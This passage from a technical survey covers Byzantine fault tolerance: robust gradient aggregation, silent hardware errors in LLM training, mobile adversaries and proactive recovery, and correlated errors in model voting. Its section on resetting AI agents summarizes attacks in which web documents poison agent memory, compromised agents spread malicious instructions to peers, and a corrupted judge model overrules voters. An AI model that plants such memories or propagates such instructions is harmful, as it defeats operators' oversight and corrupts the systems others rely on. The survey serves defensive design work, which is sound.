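- **Krum:** the server picks the one gradient that lies closest to its neighbours. Blanchard and colleagues' original rule adds up the squared distances from each gradient to the n−f−2 nearest others and chooses the gradient with the lowest total. It requires n > 2f+2.

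In an example with one parameter and seven workers, five honest workers send 10, 11, 12, 14 and 15, and two corrupt ones both send 100. Krum scores each value by adding up the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours, then picks the value with the lowest score. That value is 12, which scores 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. Each corrupt value is at distance 0 from the other, but its next two neighbours are the honest values 15 and 14, which raise its score to 14,621. Krum's choice of 12 is close to the honest average of 12.4, whereas a plain average of all seven values would give 37.4.

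These rules can tolerate corruption in nearly half the workers because they rely on a trusted server. Like the collector in the Six Sigma Agent, the server receives every worker's message directly, so no worker can equivocate. This means a = 0, and the mixed-fault condition becomes n > 2s + b. If half the workers are corrupt, the server cannot tell which half is honest. The server is also a single point of failure, but if the workers exchange gradients directly instead, they can equivocate again.

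### Attacks that look like noise

A corrupt worker can do damage without sending an extreme value. Suppose 20 of 100 workers are corrupt, and the honest gradients for one parameter average 1 with a standard deviation of 10, because each worker sees only a small sample of data. The corrupt workers all send −9. This is one standard deviation below the honest average, and about 13 honest workers send something lower. But the median of all 100 values falls to about −2.2, so using the median moves the parameter in the wrong direction. Over many steps the honest noise cancels out, while the corrupt workers keep pushing the same way. *Giskard* (2026), a scheme for private decentralized training, cites an earlier paper on getting around defences, *A Little Is Enough*, whose title describes this idea.

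The server can fix this by averaging each worker's past gradients. Averaging the last 100 reduces the standard deviation among honest workers from 10 to 1, so a worker that always sends −9 is now ten standard deviations from the honest mean. Whatever the 20 corrupt workers send, they can lower the median only to about 0.7, which still has the right sign. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) applies robust rules to the workers' momentums, which are running averages of their past gradients. The average cannot cover too long a period, because the correct gradient changes as the model learns.

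### The error that no rule removes

Averaging over past steps helps when honest workers differ by chance, but not when they hold different data. Hospitals with different patients, for example, will keep producing different gradients however many steps the server averages over. Suppose that at every step eight of ten workers send 0 and two send 1, and that up to two may be corrupt. If the two that send 1 are corrupt, the honest workers all agree on 0, so the server should output 0. If two of the workers that send 0 are corrupt instead, the honest average is 0.25. The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so its output must be wrong in at least one.

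*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) shows that when f of n workers are corrupt, any rule's worst-case squared error is at least f/(n−2f) times the honest workers' spread. The spread is the average squared distance of their gradients from the honest average. In the example, the spread is 0.1875 and f/(n−2f) is one third, so the lower bound is 0.0625, which equals the squared error.

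They also gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. This variant of Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring gradients, and practitioners had long preferred it. For 100 workers, with MultiKrum averaging n−f gradients, their formulas give the following limits as multiples of the honest spread.

| Corrupt workers | Minimum for any rule | Worst case for Krum | Worst case for MultiKrum |
|---|---|---|---|
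| 10 | 0.125 | Between 1.2 and 6.6 | Between 0.5 and 2.6 |
| 25 | 0.5 | Between 1.9 and 8.7 | Between 2.0 and 5.8 |
| 40 | 2 | Between 4.5 and 17.5 | Between 2.0 and 17.3 |

A robust rule can tolerate nearly half the workers being corrupt, but the result can be very inaccurate. Robust rules can also do harm when no workers are corrupt. If three honest workers each send an update that raises a different parameter by 1, the average raises each of the three parameters by 1/3, but the coordinate-wise median raises none of them.

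*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) reports that researchers have recently moved from analyzing each rule separately to using conditions that cover many rules at once. Bareilles and colleagues also cite work suggesting that poisoned training data can have the same effect as a false gradient, even on a single machine.

### Silent hardware errors

Workers can also send wrong gradients because of silent data corruption, in which defective hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei et al., 2025) cites Meta, which attributed six interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, and Google, which estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

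The most detailed measurements come from *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which monitored 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. At that rate, a job on 10,000 GPUs would have about one incident every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, so companies that count only interrupted jobs probably miss most incidents.

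Testing chips before use does not solve the problem. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance and found that only a quarter had shown errors in tests before deployment. About 40 percent first showed errors after roughly a year of use. When the researchers replayed the same work, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time, and others did so about once in 100 million replays. Standard hardware tests missed more than 60 percent of defective devices.

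Ma and colleagues trained identical models on healthy machines and on 15 machines that had failed tests for silent errors. The errors changed the gradient by at most 5.1 percent of its size in any step. During pretraining the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are, stayed close to normal, but the weights drifted from those of the model trained on healthy machines. In fine-tuning, some faulty machines caused sudden jumps in the loss, a few of which ruined the model.

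Robust averaging is poorly suited to such small errors, because gradients from different samples of data usually differ by much more than 5 percent. As a stricter test, engineers can have two GPUs run the same operations in the same order on the same inputs. Healthy GPUs will produce identical bits, so any difference reveals a fault.

### Catching them and what it costs

The simplest defence is to do every calculation twice. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), detecting an error normally takes twice the computation, and correcting one takes three times. In *SpareTrain*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) reduced the overhead of full duplication to between 3 and 14 percent on up to 32 GPUs by using idle GPU time and calculations that training software already repeats to save memory.

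Lei and colleagues' system, Aegis, checks selected operations. One check adds up the results of a matrix multiplication in two ways and compares the totals. Multiplying the row (1, 2) by a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (5, 6) gives (13, 16), which adds up to 29. Adding up the matrix's rows first gives 7 and 11, and 1×7 + 2×11 is also 29. If a fault turned the 16 into 18, the totals would differ. Rounding can also make them differ slightly, so Aegis repeats any suspicious calculation before it reports a fault. Another check compares fingerprints of results that the training software computes twice anyway, and this kind of check found 12 of the 18 incidents. Aegis slowed production training by 0.86 percent. Other methods later found one faulty GPU that it had missed.

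SDCHunter, a system by Zheng and colleagues, runs when engineers notice something suspicious. It splits the machines into two groups, has both repeat the same training steps, and compares their intermediate results. If the results differ, a third group can show which is wrong. The method requires fully deterministic training, including a fixed order for adding numbers, because rounding makes the total depend on the order. At ByteDance, making training deterministic changed the time per step by less than 0.01 percent. SDCHunter has found 40 defective GPUs, but it cannot detect a fault that corrupts every group in the same way.

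Other methods look for unusual values instead of exact mismatches. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes a method that checks for abnormal parameter updates and repeats the training step when it finds one. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much each worker's layers amplify their inputs and compares the result with the median for the other workers. This comparison misses some faults in the part of the model that computes how much attention to give each word. Those faults barely affect the loss at first but do the most lasting damage, so TrainSDC computes that part twice.

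| Method | What it caught | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Faults on all 8 known faulty machines in a test; vendor tests caught 2 | 0.86 percent in production, up to 2.6 percent with fuller checks |
| SDCHunter | 91 percent of artificial faults | Under 4 percent |
| TrainSDC | 63 to 71 percent of artificial faults in the forward pass, when the model computes its output | 1.65 to 6.76 percent |
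| Altenbernd and colleagues' method | Harmful updates in models of up to 1.3 billion parameters | Low, according to its designers, plus one repeated step per alarm |

The figures for Aegis and SDCHunter are the strongest evidence because both systems have found real faults in production. The other two methods have results only for artificial faults in small models.

All of these methods target accidental faults. Aegis runs its checks on the GPU it monitors, so an attacker who controls the machine could fake passing results. Comparing results across machines is harder to defeat, but it cannot detect poisoned data, because healthy machines that train on the same poisoned data produce identical gradients.

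## Compromise that moves or builds up over time

The protocols described so far guarantee nothing once more than f components are faulty, and in most of them a faulty component never recovers. The limit f therefore has to cover every component that becomes faulty during the system's lifetime. This may be reasonable for a flight of a few hours, but a service that runs for years gives an attacker time to break into one component after another until f+1 are corrupt. Drift can have the same effect without an attacker, if components become unreliable one by one and nobody restores them.

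Suppose seven replicas can tolerate two faults, and an attacker has a 1 percent chance per day of breaking into each healthy replica, independently of the others. If nobody repairs the replicas, the probability that at least three are corrupt reaches 93 percent after 100 days. If operators restore every replica to a clean state at the end of each day, the attacker has to corrupt three within one day, which happens with probability 0.003 percent. If they restore the replicas only every ten days, the probability is 2.3 percent per period. Over a year, the total risk is about 1.2 percent with daily restoration and about 57 percent with restoration every ten days. (A flaw that all seven replicas share would make these figures far worse.)

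### Attackers that move between components

Ostrovsky and Yung (1991), in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, studied an attacker who spreads through a network while operators find and clean infected machines at the same rate. At most a fixed fraction of the machines is infected in any round, but every machine may be infected at some time. They showed that the network can still compute correctly using a polynomial amount of redundancy. Researchers call such an attacker a mobile adversary, and f is then the number of components it controls at any one time.

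A component is called "cured" in the round after the attacker leaves it. These models assume that the attacker cannot change the stored code, so a cured component runs the correct program again, but its data may still be corrupt. *Tight Bound on Mobile Byzantine Agreement* (Bonnet, Défago and colleagues, 2014) compares three earlier synchronous models and adds a fourth. The models differ mainly in what information a cured component has and what it sends.

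| Model | What a cured component knows and does | Components needed | For f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buhrman's | Knows it was corrupted. The attacker moves only along with messages, so no component is in the cured state when it sends | 3f+1 | 7 |
| Garay's | Knows it was corrupted, and stays silent for one round | 4f+1 | 9 |
| Bonnet and colleagues' | Does not know. Sends everyone the same message, based on corrupt data | 5f+1 | 11 |
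| Sasaki's | Does not know. Sends messages that the attacker left behind, which may differ between recipients | 6f+1 | 13 |

Bonomi and colleagues explain these numbers with the condition for mixed faults, n > 3a + 2s + b, where a components send conflicting values, s send the same wrong value to everyone, and b are silent. The f components under attack can send conflicting values, so they add 3f. Up to f cured components add another 3f, 2f or f, depending on which of these faults they have. This derivation covers methods that trim extreme values and average the rest, but its totals match the table's numbers for exact agreement. Approximate agreement can sometimes be reached with fewer components. *An Improved Approximate Consensus Algorithm in the Presence of Mobile Faults* (2017) presents a method for Garay's model that needs ⌈7f/2⌉+1 components, or eight instead of nine for f = 2.

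### Why it costs more not to know

A component that knows it was corrupted can stay silent until it has recovered. If it does not know, one attacker can make two components support the wrong value in every round. Bonnet and colleagues used this to prove that five components cannot tolerate one moving fault in their model. Call the components A to E, and compare three runs:

| Run | Inputs | Where the attacker is | Decisions |
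|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, D and E have 0 | Alternates between A and B | C and D decide 0 |
| 2 | A, B and E have 1 | Alternates between C and D | A and B decide 1 |
| 3 | A and B have 1, C and D have 0 | Stays at E | A and B decide 1, C and D decide 0 |

In run 1, the attacker controls A in one round and B in the next. Before leaving a component, the attacker fills its memory with the data it would have had in run 2. The cured component then follows its program correctly but sends the message it would have sent in run 2. C and D therefore always see two components acting as if their input were 1 and three acting as if it were 0. Validity requires them to decide 0. Run 2 is the mirror image.

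In run 3, E behaves towards A and B as if its input were 1, and towards C and D as if it were 0. A and B cannot distinguish this run from run 2, and C and D cannot distinguish it from run 1, so the two pairs reach different decisions. If cured components could detect that they had been cured and stayed silent, only one component per round could send false messages in run 1, and the deception would fail.

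A component may also need to know when its corruption began. Bonomi, Farina and Tixeuil (2023), in *Reliable Broadcast despite Mobile Byzantine Faults*, studied broadcasts in which all correct components must deliver the same messages, even if the sender is faulty. They proved that such broadcasts are impossible when faults move between components, even if each component learns when the attacker leaves it. If it also learns when the attacker arrived, a continuing series of broadcasts is possible, provided n is greater than 5f.

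Preventing equivocation reduces the number of components needed, as it does for faults that stay in place. In *Mobile Byzantine Agreement in a Trusted World*, Pan and Potop-Butucaru give each component a trusted counter that numbers its messages. This lowers the minimum from 4f+1 to 3f+1 in Garay's model, and from 3f+1 to 2f+1 in Buhrman's.

Even with enough components, agreement requires at least one of them to stay uncorrupted for a number of rounds proportional to the total number of components, according to Bonnet and colleagues. The components also have to confirm their decision in every later round, because the attacker can erase it from any component it visits.

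### A crash that follows the leader

Nicola Santoro and Peter Widmayer proved that an attacker in a synchronous network can keep a deterministic protocol from ever finishing, even by crashing only one component at a time and moving to another after each round. If the protocol has a single known leader, the attacker can crash each new leader in turn.

*Beyond Leaderless* (Abraham, Alpturer and colleagues, 2026) counters this by using several leaders and choosing among them at random, too late for the attacker to use the result. If the attacker can crash one replica at a time, each turn has two leaders, and both send a proposal. Each replica votes for all the proposals it has received and releases a piece of a random number with its vote. Once 2f+1 pieces are released, they reveal which leader ranks first, and each vote counts for the highest-ranked proposal it includes.

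The attacker has to interrupt a leader before learning the ranking, so it picks the wrong one at least half the time. If both leaders are honest when the turn starts, the replicas therefore need at most two turns on average. The protocol uses 3f+1 replicas and tolerates up to f faults, counting crashes and Byzantine faults together. However, only the crashes can move between replicas. A replica that becomes Byzantine stays Byzantine, so a long-lived system still needs some way to restore it.

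### Restoring replicas on a schedule

An attacker may leave a corrupted replica working normally until enough others are under control. Operators who repair only the replicas that misbehave will miss it. Castro and Liskov, in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, therefore restore every replica at regular intervals, whether or not anyone suspects a fault. Their system extends PBFT, and any number of replicas may fail over its lifetime as long as no more than f fail within a "window of vulnerability". (Database engineers use this phrase in a different sense.)

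Recovery has five main steps:

1. A timer interrupts the replica and starts a small recovery program stored in read-only memory. The program saves the replica's data and reboots it from a write-protected disk, which removes any changes to its software.
2. The replica issues new keys for the messages that others send to it. A separate security chip signs the new keys. The chip's own private key never leaves it, so an attacker who controlled the machine cannot have copied that key.
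3. The replica asks its peers how far their logs extend, and discards any of its own entries beyond that range.
4. It sends a recovery request, which the replicas put in order like any other request. When the other replicas carry it out, they issue new keys too.
5. The replica compares its data with fingerprints that its peers confirm, and fetches only the parts that are missing or corrupt.

The replica keeps taking part in the protocol except while it reboots. It may never have been faulty, and removing it could push the number of faults above what the protocol can tolerate.

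The new keys also prevent false votes from accumulating. Suppose a system of four replicas tolerates one fault, and an attacker controls replica 3 on Monday and replica 2 on Tuesday. Only one replica is corrupt at any time, but the attacker could collect a false statement from each and present them together as two votes. Replicas therefore reject messages that use old keys. The window of vulnerability equals twice the interval between key changes, plus the longest time from a fault to the replica's recovery.

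Castro and Liskov measured the cost with four replicas running a file system, with new keys every 15 seconds.

| Test | Longest recovery | Window | Slowdown from recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 MB of data, 30-second reboot | 43 seconds | 4 minutes | 16 percent |
| 1 GB of data, 30-second reboot | 144 seconds | 10.5 minutes | 2 percent |
| 205 MB of data, 1-second reboot | 13 seconds | 1.5 minutes | 27 percent |

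With more data, checking and fetching the data took longer than the reboot, so recoveries had to be further apart. The longer interval also made the slowdown smaller. The tests simulated the reboots, the timer, the read-only memory and the security chip in software, so they are evidence about speed but not about whether an attacker could interfere with a recovery.

### Recovery depends on a clock

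An attacker can gain time by delaying recoveries. In *On the Resilience of Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems*, Sousa, Neves and colleagues (2006) call a system "exhaustion-safe" if it never has more faults than its designers allowed for. They proved that a fully asynchronous system cannot guarantee this if an attacker can corrupt f+1 components within some finite time, because nothing limits how long the system runs and it may still be running when that time is up. Scheduled recovery does not help if it is also asynchronous, because nothing ensures that it starts before the attacker reaches component f+1. A corrupted replica could, for example, delay its recovery by slowing its own clock.

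This result is separate from the FLP theorem and applies even to systems whose components never need to agree. PBFT's safety does not depend on timing as long as at most f replicas ever fail. But if the limit on faults applies only within a window of time, safety depends on replicas recovering on time, as Castro and Liskov acknowledge.

Sousa and colleagues solve this by dividing the system in two. The main part may be asynchronous and open to attack. The other part consists of a small trusted module in each machine, with a reliable clock and, where the modules need to communicate, a private network. These modules start the recoveries. The system is exhaustion-safe if the interval between recoveries plus the time to complete one is shorter than the shortest time an attacker needs to corrupt f+1 components. The proof depends on a given value for that shortest time, so the designer has to estimate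 the attacker's speed as well as f.

Sousa (2007), in *Proactive Resilience*, showed that a replicated service needs at least 3f+2k+1 replicas to stay available when up to f are faulty and up to k others are recovering at once. The bound follows from the quorum overlap that PBFT also relies on. A protocol cannot wait for the f faulty replicas or the k recovering ones, so a quorum can have at most n−f−k of the n replicas. Two quorums of that size share at least n−2f−2k replicas, and this must be at least f+1 to guarantee that they share an honest one, so n ≥ 3f+2k+1.

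For f = 2, a system needs nine replicas to restore one at a time and 11 to restore two at a time. If each recovery lasts two minutes, a full cycle takes 18 minutes in the first case and 12 in the second, so the two extra replicas give an attacker less time. With only seven replicas, the service stays safe but may have to pause whenever two are faulty and a third is rebooting.

Sousa, Bessani and colleagues, in *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, add early recovery for replicas that misbehave openly. If f+1 peers are certain that a replica is faulty, its trusted module restores it immediately. At most f peers are faulty, so the faulty ones cannot force a restart on their own. If some of the f+1 only suspect a fault, the replica waits for a reserved slot. It may just be overloaded, and restarting too many healthy replicas would stop the service.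 Reserving these slots makes the regular cycle ⌈f/k⌉+1 times as long (three times for f = 2 and k = 1), which gives an attacker who stays hidden more time between scheduled recoveries.

### Refreshing shared secrets

An attacker still knows what they learned from a machine after it is cleaned. This matters for shared coins and other protocols that split a secret key among the components, because an attacker who moves between machines can collect shares until they have the f+1 that reveal the key. Replacing the key would make old shares useless, but some secrets have to last for many years. The components can instead change their shares without changing the secret.

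For f = 1, a share is a point on a straight line, and the secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. If the line is 5 + 3x, the secret is 5, and the three holders, at x = 1, 2 and 3, have the shares 8, 11 and 14. To refresh the shares, each holder picks a random line through the origin, say with slopes 2, −1 and 3, and tells each other holder the line's height at that holder's position. Each holder then sums the three heights for its own position, giving totals of 4, 8 and 12, and adds its total to its share.

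The new shares are 12, 19 and 26, which lie on the line 5 + 7x. The secret is still 5, but combining an old share with a new one no longer reveals it. An attacker with the first holder's old share, 8, and the second holder's new share, 19, would draw a line that crosses the axis at −3. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number, and use curves of higher degree for larger f.

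Sousa and colleagues tested the method on six computers with 500-megahertz processors. A refresh never took more than 30 milliseconds, even when all six shares were needed to reveal the secret. When two shares were enough and an attacker could steal one per second, refreshing every 1.9 seconds took up 1.6 percent of the time. The trusted modules carried out the refresh. If an attacker could control one, that module might send wrong values and ruin the other shares, so holders would need a way to check what they receive.

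### Resetting AI systems

Resetting an AI component can mean reloading its weights (the numbers that training produced), restoring its stored memory, or emptying its context (the text it is currently working from). A reset works only if a clean copy exists and the cause of the fault is gone. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) classifies threats partly by how long they last. Some affect a single model call or session, some persist between sessions in stored memory, and some are built into the weights or the training data.

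| Source of the fault | Reset that removes it | What can bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious text in the context | Emptying the context | Reading the same text again |
| False entries in stored memory | Restoring an earlier copy of the memory | A copy made after the corruption began |
| Damage to the weights after release | Reloading the original weights | The same hardware defect or access for the attacker |
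| Flaws learned in training | None, because the original weights contain them | Every reload |
| Changes in the inputs or in other modules | None, because the component itself has not changed | – |

An agent's memory is harder to restore than a PBFT replica's data, because the replica can compare its data with copies that its peers hold, while the agent's notes may exist nowhere else. Keeping identical copies of the notes on several machines would protect against an attacker who alters one of them, but it would not help if a healthy agent read a malicious page and saved a false note in the normal way. All the copies would then contain the note, and a recovering machine would fetch it from its peers.

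Operators can restore an older backup, but they have to know when the corruption began. Chu's survey describes how a document found in a routine web search can corrupt an agent's memory and change its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session, with nothing unusual to detect at either point. Backups that go back only a week would then all contain the fault. The survey also cites a 2025 attack that planted false memories using only ordinary queries, with a success rate of 98.2 percent.

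Reloading the original weights fixes drift only if the weights have changed. If a model keeps learning from its users and its behavior slowly gets worse, reloading reverses the decline but also removes anything useful the model has learned. If a fraud detector becomes less accurate because customers now shop differently, its weights haven't changed, so reloading them does nothing. If developers have already retrained the detector to keep up, reloading the original weights makes it less accurate again. Reloading also doesn't help when two modules stop working well together because developers updated only one of them.

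Faults that spread from agent to agent can undo a reset. According to Chu, one compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to peers that trust it, until the whole group is compromised. Suppose each compromised agent corrupts one other agent per hour on average. If each is reset after half an hour, it corrupts an average of half an agent and the outbreak dies out, but if each is reset after three hours, it corrupts three others and the outbreak grows until few healthy agents are left. Resetting agents one at a time keeps the service running, but a clean agent may immediately receive instructions from a peer that is still compromised. Resetting them all together interrupts the service but avoids this problem, provided operators also clear any shared memory and waiting messages.

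The four models of mobile faults are a rough guide to how much the details of a reset matter. If a restored agent stays silent until it has checked its memory, it resembles a cured component in Garay's model, where tolerating two faults takes nine components. Malicious text may also drop out of an agent's context during a task. The agent then doesn't know it was compromised and continues from the notes it made at the time, as in Bonnet and colleagues' model, which requires 11 components. If messages it wrote under the attacker's influence are still waiting to go out, the situation is closer to Sasaki's model, which requires 13, though deleting those messages is much easier than adding two agents.

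Designers also have to decide how often to reset agents, which depends on how quickly they become compromised. There is little evidence on this rate for slow attacks. Chu surveyed work up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tests faults lasting from one session to the next or faults hidden in the weights. In the example of seven replicas with daily restoration, if designers assume a 1 percent daily chance of a break-in and the true chance is 3 percent, the daily risk of losing control is about 25 times higher than they calculated.

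## When replicas fail for the same reason

An agreement protocol's guarantee depends on the estimate of f, which usually assumes that components fail independently. Suppose ten replicas can tolerate three faults, and each replica is faulty 1 percent of the time. If the faults are independent, four or more replicas are faulty at once about two times in a million. But if all ten are copies of one model, and one input in 1,000 triggers a flaw in it, all ten fail together on that input, which is 500 times as often. Running 100 copies raises f to 33 but leaves this risk unchanged, because the same input makes all 100 fail.

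### Twenty-seven programs for one task

An old remedy, called N-version programming, is to have several teams write separate programs for the same task, run them all and use the majority output. It assumes that programs written separately will rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

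In Knight and Leveson's experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it. The program reads radar data, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the 241 outputs for each input with those of a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

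Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 percent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 127 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not in a computer's limited precision. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero degrees and forgot 180. In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault affected programs from both universities. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar".

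### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students rejected the result. They argued that the experiment's student programmers had worked casually and tested too little, and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. In their own experiment with six programs, they removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

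In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. The UCLA team had published no failure rates for its six programs and had not tested whether they failed independently. Its 64-page specification also prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. The best argument for Knight and Leveson's side is a replication by a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly. The group tested 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

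Voting still helped in Knight and Leveson's data. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a majority vote of three programs failed on about 40. Independent programs with the same failure rates would have brought this down to about one. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17, rather than the factor of more than 600 expected under independence. Butler and Finelli point out in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing can't show that independence holds at the much higher reliability aircraft need.

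In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the errors came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and 68 percent of the possible groups never failed.

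In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88 to 91 percent. That gain was 44 percent of what would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model wrote all the programs, the vote achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain.

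### How many voters a group is worth

If N voters have an average pairwise correlation of r, their average vote varies 1+(N−1)r times as much as it would if they were independent. It is therefore only as steady as the average of

N / (1 + (N−1)r)

independent voters. Fifteen voters with r = 0.5 count as 15/8, or about two. However many voters join, the effective number never exceeds 1/r.

| Correlation r | 5 voters count as | 15 voters count as | 100 voters count as | Upper limit |
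|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The effective number measures how steady the vote is, not how often it is right. Two large committees can show the difference, each with members who are right 80 percent of the time on average. In the first, each member has a 100 percent chance of being right on half the questions and a 60 percent chance on the rest. In the second, the chance is 90 percent on four fifths of the questions and 40 percent on the rest. The correlation is 0.25 in both cases, so neither committee's vote is steadier than that of four independent voters. But the first committee's majority is almost always right, while the second's is wrong on a fifth of the questions, as often as a single member.

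*Odds Law* (2026) proves that if voters are independent once the question is fixed, then with enough of them the majority is wrong exactly on the questions where each voter is right less than half the time. Shared causes that never push voters' accuracy below half only increase the number of votes needed.

Combining the votes more cleverly does not remove the problem. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, treat each error as depending partly on a difficulty that all models share and partly on chance. If each model is right 80 percent of the time and the paper's correlation parameter is 0.5, their formula gives an error rate of about 12 percent even with infinitely many models and the best possible combining rule.

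### Shared errors of language models

Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models and four-option questions, the pairs chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

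On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than a shared developer. Having the same developer raised a pair's agreement on errors by about 2 percentage points, while agreement rose by more than 13 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face data, the same developer added about 7 points, the same architecture about 8, and higher accuracy about 5. So a designer who picks the best model from each of several companies may get less diversity than expected.

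Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found a similar pattern in newer models. They tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. Models of similar ability tended to give the same answers, even if they came from different companies. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 percent.

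The average model scored about 75 percent, so the vote did better than picking a model at random. But 15 independent voters of that accuracy would have scored about 98 percent. Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and conclude that the group collectively knows the answers. This figure is weak evidence for that, because at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right on 98.7 percent of four-option questions.

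*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) gives a rough estimate of 0.59 for the correlation between different models' errors. At that correlation, 30 answers are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones. Errors were not measurably more correlated between models from the same family than between models from different families.

### When voting still helps

Voting works much better when the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose 40 percent of voters give the right answer and the other 60 percent split evenly among six wrong ones. The right answer wins 40 to 10, although most voters are wrong. If the wrong votes all go to one answer, that answer wins 60 to 40.

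Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested voting among up to 30 copies of each of 13 small models. Eleven of the models answered before giving their reasons, and going from one copy to 30 changed their accuracy by at most one percentage point. The other two reasoned first; their copies were less correlated, and voting raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points. For one of the models that answered first, making the output more random did not help, because the extra variety went into wrong answers and left the most common answer unchanged.

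Mixing different models gave larger gains over the average member. The best group of five had a correlation of 0.37, making it equivalent to about two independent voters. It scored 83.2 percent, above its average member's 61.0 but below its strongest member's 86.8. For numerical estimates, averaging can beat the strongest member, because some models guess too high where others guess too low. The averaged estimates of five models from different developers had an average error of 1.45 powers of ten, compared with 1.80 for the best single model.

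The comparison with the best single model also leaves out a main reason for having replicas. An operator who relies on one model has no backup if an attacker corrupts it, and may not know in advance which model is best for a new task.

Replicas can differ in their inputs as well as their weights. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) describes three classifiers that run on the same base model but receive different inputs. Their majority vote was right 87.7 percent of the time, more often than any one classifier.

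Another option is to compare the reasons behind the votes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to find the step where the agents' reasoning diverges and judge which branch is better supported. This raised accuracy by about 3 points over majority voting. On school mathematics problems where only a minority of agents was right, it chose the right answer 65 percent of the time. But the judging model is a single component, so an attacker who controls it can overrule all the voters.

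Designers can also change how many votes an action needs. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) analysed 174,384 votes by 28 models on yes-or-no screening tasks. Thresholds based on the severity of each kind of mistake reduced losses by 13 percent compared with a simple majority, even when the calculation ignored correlations between the models' errors.

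### Listing the sets that can fail together

To account for shared causes of failure, a designer can replace the single number f with a list of the sets of components that may fail together, called fail-prone sets. Any smaller set inside a listed one may fail too. Without signatures, or with no known limit on message delay, agreement requires that no three of the listed sets together include every component. If the list contains every set of f components, this requirement is the same as n > 3f, as *Consensus Beyond Thresholds* (2020) explains. *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q^2 adversary structures* credits Martin Hirt and Ueli Maurer with extending limits of one third and one half to such lists in 1997.

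Mizrahi and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Multivalued Consensus*, use a one-round protocol to show why the condition matters. Every component sends its input to all the others. A component outputs a value y if it received y from everyone except a set of components that might all be faulty, and otherwise outputs a default. Suppose one honest component outputs y and another outputs z. Three sets are on the list: those that did not send y to the first, those that did not send z to the second, and those that are actually faulty. Three listed sets cannot cover the whole system, so some component is in none of them. That component is honest and sent y to the first and z to the second. Honest components send everyone the same input, so y and z are equal.

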